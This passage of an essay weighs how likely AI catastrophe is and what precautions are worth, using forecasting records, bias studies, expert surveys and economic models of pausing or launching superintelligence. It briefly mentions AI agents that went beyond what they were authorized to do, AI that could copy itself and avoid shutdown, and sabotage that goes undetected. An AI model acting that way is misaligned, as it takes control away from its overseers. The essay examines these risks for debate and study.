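To reach MIRI's 95 to 99%, the colleague has to be about 99% sure of each claim. The theorems don't justify that much confidence even in the claim about power, because they assume goals nobody chose and conflict with Gallow's results once an agent may care about how it acts. The other three claims depend mainly on analogies. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that these are easy calls. But a chess player knows that the result against Kasparov is an easy call because he can look up the ratings. The colleague has no such record for these claims, so his main reason for putting one at 99% instead of 80% is how obvious it seems to him, which is an intuition about superhuman AI.

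He needs much less confidence in each claim to support a substantial credence. If he assigns each claim 80%, which leaves plenty of room for Gallow and for Belrose and Pope to be right, the result is still 41%. As with the lists of six conditions, that figure depends on how he divides the argument, and it leaves out other routes to catastrophe, such as people using AI to seize power.

The table is also awkward for the engineer, because to keep her credence at 1% she has to give the four claims about 32% each or find one that she thinks is almost certainly false. She could give 80% to three of them and 2% to the claim that training produces dangerous goals. Belrose and Pope do something similar by putting scheming at 0.1%, but their conclusion then depends almost entirely on what they know about training.

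## Whether past errors lean in one direction

The symmetry objection holds only if nobody knows which way intuition about superhuman AI errs. People should ignore a bathroom scale whose readings have nothing to do with their weight, but if a scale always reads two kilograms light, they should keep using it and add two kilograms. Likewise, if intuition consistently makes AI seem safer than it is, people should correct for that by raising their credence in catastrophe, and if it consistently makes AI seem more dangerous than it is, they should lower it.

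A record of past predictions can show how large a correction should be. Suppose the engineer finds in her old diaries that things she gave a 2% chance happened 10% of the time. The next time she feels like saying 2%, she should say something closer to 10%, even if she has heard no new argument.

A record of past errors can correct an intuition only if it comes from similar cases. A scale that reads two kilograms light under an adult may be accurate for a parcel. Nobody has a record of tested predictions about superhuman AI, so any correction has to come from predictions about something else, such as epidemics or today's AI. Someone who accepts the domain argument should be wary of such a correction, because errors may not carry over between domains any better than skill does.

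### Biases that might push each way

People on both sides have explanations of why the other side's intuitions go wrong:

| Proposed bias | Pushes toward | How it would work | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissing the unfamiliar | Reassurance | An event seems improbable because nothing like it has happened before | Conjecture for AI |
| Underestimating exponential growth | Reassurance | People extend a steepening curve as if it were nearly straight | Measured for epidemics |
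| Neglecting scale | Reassurance | Killing everyone hardly seems worse than killing a million people | Measured for wildlife |
| Vivid stories | Alarm | A disaster that people have watched in films comes to mind easily and so seems likely | For AI, measurements of exposure and worry, but not of the effect on estimates |
| Selection of arguments | Alarm | People put more effort into finding and spreading arguments for doom than arguments against it | Conjecture |

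The error about exponential growth is the best documented. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* describes an experiment from March 2020 in which people guessed the number of coronavirus cases for each of the previous five days. Their average guesses rose in almost a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they underestimated the growth by 45.7%. Knowing about the error doesn't prevent it. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* reports an experiment in which most people expected others to underestimate the number of cases and then did so themselves. They did better when the experimenters gave them the doubling time instead of the daily growth rate.

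*Intuition and exponential growth* lists the adoption of new technologies as a process that can grow exponentially, at least for a while. So the same error might well affect how people picture the progress of AI. Its effect on their view of the danger is less clear, because there is no measured trend in danger for them to extrapolate.

Neglect of scale is an error about how much an outcome matters, rather than how likely it is. In a well-known survey by Desvousges and colleagues, people said they would pay about $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds and $88 to save 200,000. Someone who neglects the scale of extinction may do far too little to prevent it and still estimate its probability correctly.

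People don't always dismiss the unfamiliar. Victorian doctors speculated in medical journals that the speed and jolting of trains could drive passengers insane. Strangeness can make a new thing seem either unreal or unsafe, and the engineer and her colleague may have had these two reactions to the same idea.

Films could also bias estimates of AI risk in either direction. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) cites a survey in which 58% of respondents said they got information about AI from films, television and social media. In another survey, only 19% had seen none of several AI films such as *The Terminator*. When Cave and colleagues showed people in Britain eight common stories about AI, most of the stories caused more concern than excitement. Newspaper coverage, however, was more often optimistic than pessimistic. None of this shows that films raise anyone's estimate of the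 risk, let alone raise it too far. A person who has seen a film about murderous robots may find the risk easier to picture, or may dismiss it because it sounds like the film.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard that was followed by a two-sided conversation. The median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI, if its development went ahead unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70% during the event, and those who knew least about the subject beforehand moved the most. People who go to a talk on AI risk aren't typical, as the initial 50% suggests. Their estimates moved easily, but they may have learned something true or been swayed by a good speaker, and we can't tell whether the shift was an error without knowing the actual risk.

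The forecaster Nuño Sempere worries that selection has skewed the available arguments, because a small, intelligent community has spent years producing arguments that AI will be disastrous and no comparable community has put the same effort into finding arguments that it won't. Suppose 20 good arguments exist on each side. If a hundred people look for the alarming ones and find 15, while five people look for the reassuring ones and find three, a newcomer will meet five alarming arguments for each reassuring one, even though the two sides are equally strong. The number of arguments she meets on each side is therefore a poor guide to which side is stronger.

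Sempere's point gives her no reason to reject any particular argument, since the number of people looking for an argument doesn't affect whether it is sound. His premise about effort is also only an impression, and it may be out of date. AI companies now have a strong financial incentive to look for arguments that their products are safe.

### Forecasts of what AI can do

The clearest sign of a consistent error comes from forecasts of AI's abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a late-2025 survey that asked how the best AI system would do on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% accuracy in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute concluded in 2026 that the median expert was substantially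 underestimating progress. A reader pointed out that the score was less dramatic than it looks, because GPT-5.2 had solved five of only 15 hard problems, and earlier models had together solved three.

The institute's older forecasts show the same error. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* scores 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that have since had an answer. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and AI experts 8.6%, to what happened in July 2025, when AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Averaged over four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given 9.7% to the results that occurred and experts 24.6%. (These aren't four independent mistakes, since much the same advance in language models lay behind all of them.)

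Forecasters don't underestimate every new technology. In the same tournament where they were too conservative about AI, both groups were too hopeful about green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

The direction of the error also depends on who was forecasting. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had expected progress to be much slower than it was, and AI experts had expected it to be somewhat slower. He includes himself among those who expected too little. Leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic, and developments they predicted in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

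Some of the most worried forecasters also expected AI to improve too quickly. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that on numerical measures AI was improving at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. According to Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, even that figure may make the fast forecasts look more accurate than they were. Using data from inside OpenAI and Google, he found that the tasks AI can finish in real research work are much shorter than benchmarks imply, and that the gap is growing. Other forecasts were fairly accurate. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says that the combined forecast in its survey for 2025 was about right on benchmarks, but too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI.

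People who expected little from AI have mostly underestimated how fast it would progress, while some of those who expected the most have overestimated it. If each group corrected for its past errors, their views on the speed of progress would move closer together. For most people, that would mean expecting more from AI than they did.

### Why this doesn't settle the danger

Suppose the engineer gives a 40% chance that people will build superhuman AI this century and a 1% chance that catastrophe would follow if they did. Her credence in catastrophe by this route is 0.4%. If she then learns that people like her have underestimated AI and raises the 40% to 90%, that credence rises to 0.9%. Even if she became certain that superhuman AI was coming, it would rise only to 1%, because the benchmark scores have given her no reason to change her 1% estimate.

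More capable AI would also be better at useful things, including finding flaws in its own safeguards. Someone who has underestimated how well AI can attack a computer network has probably also underestimated how well it can defend one.

People can raise their estimate of AI's power without expecting it to end badly, as the Forecasting Research Institute's panel shows. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the institute's survey from April and May 2026, which used a ten-point scale of how much a technology changes society, with electricity at 8 and the rise of humans at 10. Experts who had also answered nine months earlier raised their average forecast for AI in 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06, and superforecasters raised theirs from 7.50 to 7.89. Yet 57.5% of the experts and 69.8% of the superforecasters expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years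 to be positive. They may still see a small chance of disaster, but their answers show little alarm.

A more direct test is to compare forecasters' accuracy on the short-term questions of 2022 with their estimates of the long-term risks. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant connection between the two, so the results so far don't show whose estimate of the danger to trust.

Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, draws a similar distinction between predicting that AI will improve quickly and predicting that it will transform the world. He thinks the people who predicted fast improvement were clearly right, and this makes him more puzzled that the expected economic growth and job losses haven't arrived. The growth and job losses may just be late, as the effects of new technologies often are. But he is right that correctly predicting fast improvement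 doesn't earn anyone credit for predicting that AI will transform the world.

Faster progress does increase the danger somewhat, because people will have less time to learn how to control superhuman AI if it arrives in five years instead of 50. Someone who feels safe mainly because she expects decades of safety research should worry more when she learns that she has underestimated progress. She wouldn't have this reason to worry if she felt safe because she thought trained systems won't acquire dangerous goals.

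### Eleven skeptics and eleven worriers

If the two sides differed because one had missed evidence or failed to follow an argument, a long conversation should bring them together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes such a conversation. The institute recruited 11 skeptics of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about it. For eight weeks in spring 2023, they read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

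The skeptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate accounted for little of that small drop. In the full report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues note that six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and that three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

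"Existential catastrophe" here meant that humanity died out, or that the world economy or population collapsed to a tiny fraction of its present size and stayed there for at least a million years. A future in which a large human population lived under the permanent control of AI wouldn't have counted, so the skeptics' 0.12% doesn't cover everything people mean by catastrophe.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap, since each group could summarize the other's arguments well. Disagreement over whether capable AI is coming doesn't explain it either. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. If all of the risk came from AI of that kind, a skeptic who became certain it would arrive would raise her risk estimate from 0.12% to only about 0.13%.

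The skeptics and the concerned participants disagreed about how long AI would take to get far beyond humans at everything that matters, how often it would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median skeptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045. A habit of underestimating AI could matter most for these dates. If skeptics have expected progress in mathematics and programming too late, their date of 2450 may also be too late, though a three-year record can't show by how much.

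The skeptics also started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often been fatal to less intelligent ones. The concerned participants were more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, while the skeptics wanted demonstrations. One of the best questions the two groups found for narrowing their disagreement was whether an independent evaluator would report by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. A typical pair of opponents stood 22.7 percentage points apart, and learning the answer would be expected to close that gap by only 1.2 points.

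The skeptics also saw a substantial risk from AI, but thought most of it would come later. When asked about a wider range of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, such as AI halving the human population or making life miserable, they gave a median probability of 30%, against 40% for the concerned group.

The concerned group's estimate of 20% is more than 160 times the skeptics' 0.12%, so at least one group must be badly wrong about this century. In a discussion under the institute's summary, one reader argued that the concerned group was more likely to be wrong. Like Hume, he distrusted long arguments about the future, and he said this one had not persuaded a group of smart people chosen for their record of good predictions. He added that worried people have a motive to stay worried, because if they are right they are among the most important people in history, while a superforecaster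 would lose little by moving to 2 or 3%. Another reader thought the concerned group relied on theory only because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to.

The first reader has a point about motives, but he may put too much trust in the skeptics' record. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on geopolitical questions, and in the 2022 tournament they predicted AI benchmark results less accurately than the experts did. They could still be right about extinction, but an argument about AI can be good even if it fails to persuade them.

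### Alarms that came to nothing

There have been fewer failed predictions that a technology would end the world than people who think AI will be fine often suggest. The doctors who worried about train passengers' sanity don't seem to have thought trains would wipe out humanity. A man in Hawaii did go to court in 2008 to stop the Large Hadron Collider, in case it made a black hole that swallowed the Earth, but physicists agreed it was safe. Programmers warned that computers would fail at the start of 2000 and then spent years fixing them, so the quiet New Year doesn't show that they were wrong to warn.

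A list of extinction warnings also has the same weakness as the record of human survival, because nobody would be alive to add a warning that had come true.

Some supposed false alarms are about AI itself. In Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Alexander discusses opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests for the largest AI systems. They said people had feared systems trained with a hundredth as much computing power, and then a tenth as much, and that both had turned out to be safe. Alexander compares their reasoning to that of a patient who wants to try an experimental drug. His doctor warns him that 100 mg might not be safe, but he takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. He decides that she is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies.

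The doctor said only that 100 mg might kill him. A warning like that loses a little credibility when nothing happens. In Alexander's example, someone is evenly split between a theory that each new weapon the United States sends to Ukraine has a 2% chance of provoking a nuclear attack and a theory that the chance is zero. After three weapons and no attack, her credence in the first theory should fall only from 50% to 48.5%.

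Failed warnings should count more heavily against people who were more confident in them. Suppose one forecaster gives each new generation of AI systems a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and another gives it a 50% chance. A listener compares each of them separately with someone who says the chance is zero, starting at even odds. After five generations without a catastrophe, her credence has fallen to about 47% for the first forecaster and 3% for the second. Many of the AI warnings that critics list as failures were calls for testing or regulation, which people can make without thinking a catastrophe is likely.

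Readers of Astral Codex Ten asked when a person who keeps expecting something should give up. One reader worked out an answer for someone who is 99% sure that an event will happen within the next 1,000 days, with each day equally likely. One day without the event should barely lower her confidence, but after 990 such days it should have fallen to about 50%. This method requires a timetable, and as another reader objected, there is no standard one for AI.

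Alexander's reply also depends on the danger growing until something happens. The doctor was bound to be right eventually because any drug is toxic at a high enough dose. Alexander admits that the reply wouldn't help someone who announces before every election that the winners will abolish democracy, because nothing makes that more likely each time. He argues that AI is like the drug because it would be surprising if AI never learned to hack important systems or help terrorists. That was a safe prediction, but it is not similarly inevitable that AI will at some level of ability escape human control and kill everyone, and people who deny that it will aren't making the patient's mistake. The reply shows that past false alarms are weak evidence of safety, but it doesn't settle whether a sufficiently capable AI would kill everyone.

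### What current systems add

The skeptics in the collaboration said that demonstrations would persuade them more than theory would. The incidents of 2026, in which AI agents went beyond what anyone had authorized, are demonstrations of a sort. The structural argument implies that a system will take useful steps its makers didn't intend, which is part of what instrumental convergence means. People predicted this long before any agent could act that way, and they deserve some credit.

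The incidents give only limited support to the argument for catastrophe, because an agent can overstep to finish a task without having the large, lasting goals that the argument depends on. Careless permissions and weak supervision would also lead agents to overstep, whatever their goals, and Kapoor and Narayanan largely explain the incidents this way.

Suppose both groups in the collaboration agreed that such incidents were five times as probable if the concerned group's picture of AI was right, an assumption generous to that group. Its median would rise from 20% to about 56%, and the skeptics' from 0.12% to about 0.6%. The gap between them would grow to 55 percentage points, even though both groups had learned the same thing from the same evidence.

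The incidents contrast with developers' own assessments, some of which rate the risk from misaligned models as low. In a 2025 pilot report, for example, Anthropic judged it very unlikely, though not out of the question, that its model Claude Opus 4 would act on its own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Developers know more about their models than outsiders do, but they have an interest in the answer. Anthropic's assessment was compatible with less serious misbehavior, so an agent that oversteps doesn't automatically refute an assessment of this kind.

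Anthropic reasoned in part that Claude Opus 4 wasn't capable enough to carry out complicated sabotage without getting caught. That is a good reason to feel safe with that model, but a superhuman system would by definition lack that limitation. The incidents are also limited as evidence, because people discovered them and could stop the agents involved. They suggest what an AI system may try to do, but not what happens when nobody can stop it.

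A trend would be more informative than either. If agents overstepped less as they became more capable, with the same training methods, permissions and supervision, the engineer would have some reason to expect further improvement. If they overstepped more, her colleague would have a reason to expect worse. But developers change all three conditions from one model to the next, so it is hard to tell whether a change in behavior comes from the model's abilities or from the precautions around it.

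## Whether unequal stakes settle the question

The engineer and her colleague may never agree on how likely catastrophe is, but they might still agree on what to do about it. A homeowner who can't tell whether her street will flood this year may buy a pump anyway, because she would waste only a few hundred dollars if no flood came but may lose the house if one came and she had no pump. Someone could fully accept the symmetry objection and still reason about AI this way.

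### When protection is worth its price

For a buyer who wants the best result on average, protection against a disaster is worth buying when the reduction in the disaster's probability, multiplied by the loss the disaster would cause, is greater than the price of the protection. If a flood would do $200,000 of damage and a $500 pump lowers the chance of that damage from 1% to 0.5%, the pump saves $1,000 on average. The homeowner should buy it, even though she is 99% sure that there will be no flood. If the pump lowered the chance only to 0.9%, it would save $200 on average, and she should not buy it. The decision depends on how much the protection reduces the risk, so even a 50% risk does not justify spending on protection if nothing can reduce it.

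The Stanford economist Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. Jones points out that avoiding a 1% chance of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). He also notes that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3%.

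To derive a budget from this, he has to assume how effective the spending would be. In his central case, the risk is 1%, spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it, and no amount of spending could remove more than half. The best plan is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade. In most of the cases he tries, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified even if future generations count for nothing. The exceptions are mainly cases where the risk is low and the spending ineffective. Stanford GSB (2026) quotes him as saying that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

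On the same figures, the probability still matters a great deal. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years comes to about $8,500 a person. At $10 million a life, that is worth it if it lowers each person's chance of dying by at least 0.085 percentage points. For the concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate, whose median estimate was 20%, the spending would have to remove less than one part in 200 of the risk. For the skeptics, at 0.12%, it would have to remove about 70%. Someone whose credence is 0.01% couldn't justify the spending even if it removed the risk entirely. So high stakes can lead people with very different credences to the same choice, but only within limits. A person with an imprecise credence may find that a measure is worth its cost at one end of their range and not at the other.

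### Averaging over models

If the engineer distrusts her intuition, she needs another way to estimate the risk. Chappell, the agnostic who leans towards a 1% risk from all causes, thinks she should divide her confidence among several methods. She could reason from humanity's record of never having wiped itself out, or from the absence of visible aliens, which might mean that something usually destroys civilizations before they spread. She could also defer to experts or judge the arguments directly.

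The gloomiest method then has most of the influence:

| Model | Credence in the model | Risk according to the model | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring | 70% | 0.01% | 0.007% |
| Middling | 25% | 1% | 0.25% |
| Gloomy | 5% | 30% | 1.5% |
| All three | 100% | | about 1.76% |

A person with these credences thinks the reassuring model is probably right, yet her overall credence in catastrophe is about 176 times the figure it gives. The gloomy model accounts for 85% of the total. If she learned that the reassuring model's figure should have been zero, the total would fall only to 1.75%. If she lowered her credence in the gloomy model from 5% to 1% and moved the difference to the reassuring one, the total would fall to about 0.56%. To get it below 0.1%, she would have to give the gloomy model less than one chance in 300 of being right, even if the other two models' figures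 were both zero. Chappell doubts that anyone is entitled to that much confidence. He can imagine an argument that would lower his own estimate from 1% to 0.1%, but not one that would persuade him to stop worrying altogether.

The arithmetic is correct. If the three models cover the possibilities, her credence has to be their weighted average. The 5% is harder to defend. Nobody can check these models against a record of superhuman AI systems, so she has to judge how plausible each one is, and the domain argument gives her little reason to trust that judgment. Averaging therefore only moves her reliance on intuition from the risk to the weights. The list of models may also be skewed, since it includes only those that someone has worked out, and Sempere suspects that people have put more work into the pessimistic ones.

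The same averaging also inflates credence in good outcomes. Suppose a person is estimating the chance that superhuman AI would let people live in good health for centuries. She puts 70% on a model that gives this a 0.01% chance, 25% on one that gives it 1%, and 5% on one that gives it 30%. Her overall credence is again about 1.76%, and it comes mostly from the model she believes least. If the benefit would be as good as catastrophe would be bad, the two cancel out. If the benefit would be larger, averaging favors developing superhuman AI sooner.

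In January 2026 Chappell offered a shorter argument about AI alone. He says people will eventually build superintelligence, and that a reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance that this happens within five years. He argues that nobody can be confident humanity would survive it for long, and that people might lose control gradually even if AI never made a sudden leap. He thinks a 1% chance of building a technology within a decade that humanity might not survive is a credible risk that people shouldn't neglect. He concludes that AI risk calls for urgent research and precautions, but leaves open which precautions. He is arguing against people who think the subject isn't worth discussing.

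The 1% here is the chance that the technology arrives, and Chappell doesn't estimate the chance that it would then kill everyone. Someone who puts that second chance at 10% therefore puts the chance of catastrophe within the decade at 0.1%. On Jones's valuation of life, a program costing 1% of GDP for ten years would have to remove 85% of this risk to be worthwhile, while one costing a hundredth as much would have to remove only 0.85%. So the argument is a good one for research and cheap precautions, but a weak one for expensive measures.

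One reader replied that the chance of superintelligence in any particular decade is far below 1%, and that nobody can do useful safety research on a technology that doesn't exist. Chappell answered that superintelligence is more likely than usual to arrive in a decade when progress in AI has already surprised almost everyone. The objection about research would be more serious if correct, because the size of a risk doesn't matter if nothing reduces it. But that objection is harder to defend now that researchers can study real AI agents that exceed their instructions.

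### What waiting is worth

People can rebuild a flooded house, but nobody could undo human extinction. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed how irreversibility affects a decision. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), they considered a choice between preserving a wilderness and developing it, when nobody yet knows how much people will value the wilderness later. A society that preserves it can still develop it next year, but a society that develops it can't change its mind. If better information is on the way, keeping the choice open is worth something extra, even to someone who doesn't mind taking risks. This is option value. (Economists call this version of it quasi-option value, which the guide *Option value* defines as the gain from learning something new before making an irreversible decision.)

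Suppose that building superhuman AI now pays 10 if it is safe and costs 100 if it isn't. Waiting reveals which it is, and building after that pays 9 if it is safe. If it turns out to be unsafe, nobody builds it, and the result is zero. With a risk of p, the average result of building now is

10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p,

and the average result of waiting is 9(1 − p) = 9 − 9p. Waiting is better when 101p is greater than 1, which means whenever the risk is above about 1%.

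| Risk that the AI is unsafe | Build now | Wait and learn | Never build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 9.45 | 8.96 | 0 |
| 1% | 8.90 | 8.91 | 0 |
| 5% | 4.50 | 8.55 | 0 |
| 10% | −1.00 | 8.10 | 0 |
| 20% | −12.00 | 7.20 | 0 |

At a 5% risk, building now is much better than never building, but waiting is better still, because it would avoid almost all of the danger and give up only a tenth of the benefit. The engineer could therefore think that AI is probably safe and want people to build it, but still want them to wait.

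Now suppose that waiting provides no new information about the risk. Waiting and then building gains 9 if the AI is safe and loses 100 if it isn't, for an average of 9 − 109p. That is worse than building now at any risk short of certainty, so the choice is between building now and never building. Building now is better if the risk is below about 9%; otherwise it is better never to build. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* draws the same conclusion for cost-benefit analysis in general, that delay has no benefit if more time can't resolve the ignorance.

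Most real tests would be only partly informative. If a test catches half of the unsafe systems and never rejects a safe one, the risk at which waiting becomes better than building now rises from about 1% to about 2%. If it catches only a tenth of them, waiting is never the best choice, because at any risk high enough to justify the delay, it is better not to build the system at all.

Agnostics who think no evidence could ever settle whether superhuman AI is dangerous can't also recommend waiting until the evidence is in. Yudkowsky and Soares face a similar problem with short delays, because they think tests on weaker systems can't show how a superhuman one would behave. Waiting would still help if it gave researchers time to make the technology safer, even if they learned nothing about how dangerous it had been. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* says delay can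 be better only if people expect to make better decisions later or to have better options. It also warns that delay can mean missing an opportunity altogether.

### The costs of delay

In the example, waiting means a loss of only 1 out of 10. Nick Bostrom, who did much to spread the idea that superintelligence might destroy humanity, now argues that the loss may be far greater. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building it to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette.

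He supposes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. He assumes that superintelligence, if it went well, could cut everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone, launching raises average life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%. If a good outcome added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

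These limits take it for granted that a safe superintelligence would deliver the long lives. Someone less sure of that gets lower limits, but they fall surprisingly slowly:

| Chance that a safe superintelligence brings 1,400-year lives (otherwise 40 years) | Highest risk of extinction at which launching still raises life expectancy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 97% |
| 10% | 77% |
| 1% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 3% |

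A 1% chance of a very long life is enough to make a 25% risk of killing everyone look worthwhile. Averaging over models can easily produce that 1%, so someone who takes catastrophe seriously because of such averaging has to take this table seriously too. She could avoid this conclusion by denying that a life of 1,400 years is 35 times as good as one of 40 years. Bostrom himself says few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once. Giving later years less weight makes his models more cautious, but not by much.

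The 97% also comes from comparing an immediate launch with no launch ever, which leaves out launching later. In Bostrom's model with a variable launch date, about 2.5% of people die during each year of delay, so delay is worthwhile only while safety work is lowering the risk quickly. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The first year's work lowers the risk by about 2 percentage points. But the 2.5% of people who die that year lose an 80% chance of a long life, which is also a loss of about 2 points. Waiting is barely worthwhile, and the best delay is about eight months. In the tables of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the same rate of progress justifies no delay if the risk starts at 5%, and about nine years if it starts at 50%.

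In the tables, if safety work achieves nothing, launching immediately is the best choice even at a risk of 95%, because waiting lets people die without reducing the risk. But if people value each later year 3% less than the one before, the best choice at a risk of 50% changes from launching immediately to never launching.

Bostrom suggests moving quickly until a system is ready, then pausing for some months or a few years before fully deploying it. He expects safety research to go fastest at that point, because researchers would have the actual system to study. When he adds safety tests to his model, the best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing, rather than to set a fixed date. This is option value again, which he notes exists only if the people in charge are willing to let the results change their decision.

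In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly in favor of rushing and calls that position abhorrent. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, one reader predicted that people would quote its surgery comparison in favor of acceleration and forget how much the calculation assumes away. The reply was that the interests of existing people are only one part of a reasonable view, and that it helps to study one part at a time. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own.

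### Money, years and future people

Long lives do most of the work in Bostrom's argument. A promise of wealth alone would justify much less risk, as Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, shows with a model in which AI raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but might kill everyone at the start. The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones describes this with a number, γ. If γ is 1, doubling what a person consumes halves the value of her next dollar. If γ is 2, doubling it cuts that value to a quarter, and if γ is 3, to an eighth. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting in each case:

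| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, there is a limit to how good a year of life can be, and people in rich countries are already fairly close to it. Even infinite wealth then justifies only a small gamble. The limit doesn't apply to additional years of life, so halving the death rate justifies a much larger gamble.

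Jones warns that the results are sensitive to numbers nobody knows. In a simpler version of the model, with γ equal to 1, if running AI carries a 1% risk of extinction each year, society should run it for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction in exchange for a 55-fold increase in consumption. If the yearly risk is 2%, society should shut AI down immediately. He says he made both figures up.

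These calculations mostly concern whether to take a gamble, not when. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* by adding the option to pause, and after he corrected a coding error in August 2025, some pauses turned out to be worthwhile.

The case for delay becomes much stronger if people who don't exist yet also count. Suppose humanity could last another million years. A ten-year delay would take up about 0.001% of that time, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.001 percentage points. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile for a similar reason.

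But caring about future people doesn't always favor caution. Jones describes a world in which the same number of people are born each year, forever, and everyone's life counts equally. If AI would double the length of every life, a 50% chance of extinction would be acceptable, because a 50% chance of twice as much life is worth the same as what people already have. The gamble makes sense only if it can't be postponed. If people could have the longer lives ten years later at a lower risk, they should wait.

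The million-year figure is also an assumption. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that if the risk of extinction stays high in every century, humanity has little future to protect. At a constant 20% per century, it would last about 500 years on average, and a ten-year delay would use up 2% of that. Chappell replies that the risk might fall, for instance if people spread to other stars or if safe AI protected them. Someone who gives this a 10% chance and thinks humanity would then last a million years would expect about 100,000 years on average, almost all of it from the hopeful scenario. Here, averaging over models makes the expected future longer, which favors caution.

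Delay can also raise other risks. If nuclear war and engineered diseases carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and a safe superhuman AI would end those dangers, then each year of waiting has to lower the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the two kinds of risk against each other and is surprised at how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent from AI. He adds that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept even more risk.

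### Precautions that backfire

Precautions might do harm as well as waste effort, a possibility this section has not yet considered. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Work might move to less careful countries or into secret military programs. Hardware might keep improving during the pause, so that AI would advance explosively once the pause ended. A government that built a strong apparatus to enforce the pause might keep it and use it for other things. A pause that came too early might seem pointless, making people unwilling to pause later when it would help. And a temporary pause might become permanent, which would also be an irreversible loss if the technology would have been safe.

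Pointing to the high stakes does not answer this objection. Suppose a pause has a 60% chance of lowering the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points and a 40% chance of raising it by 3. On average the pause leaves the risk unchanged, so its expected benefit is zero however large the loss would be. If the two chances are equal, the pause raises the risk by half a percentage point on average, and a larger loss strengthens the case against pausing. High stakes make it more important to choose the right policy, but they don't show which policy is right. Greaves's problem of complex cluelessness arises here.

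Someone alarmed about AI can reply that carrying on as before may also make things worse, and that some precautions have few ways to backfire. Bostrom is relatively favorable to a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra care. This pause needs no enforcement and ends when a competitor catches up. But he thinks the leading companies are only months apart, so it would have to be short.

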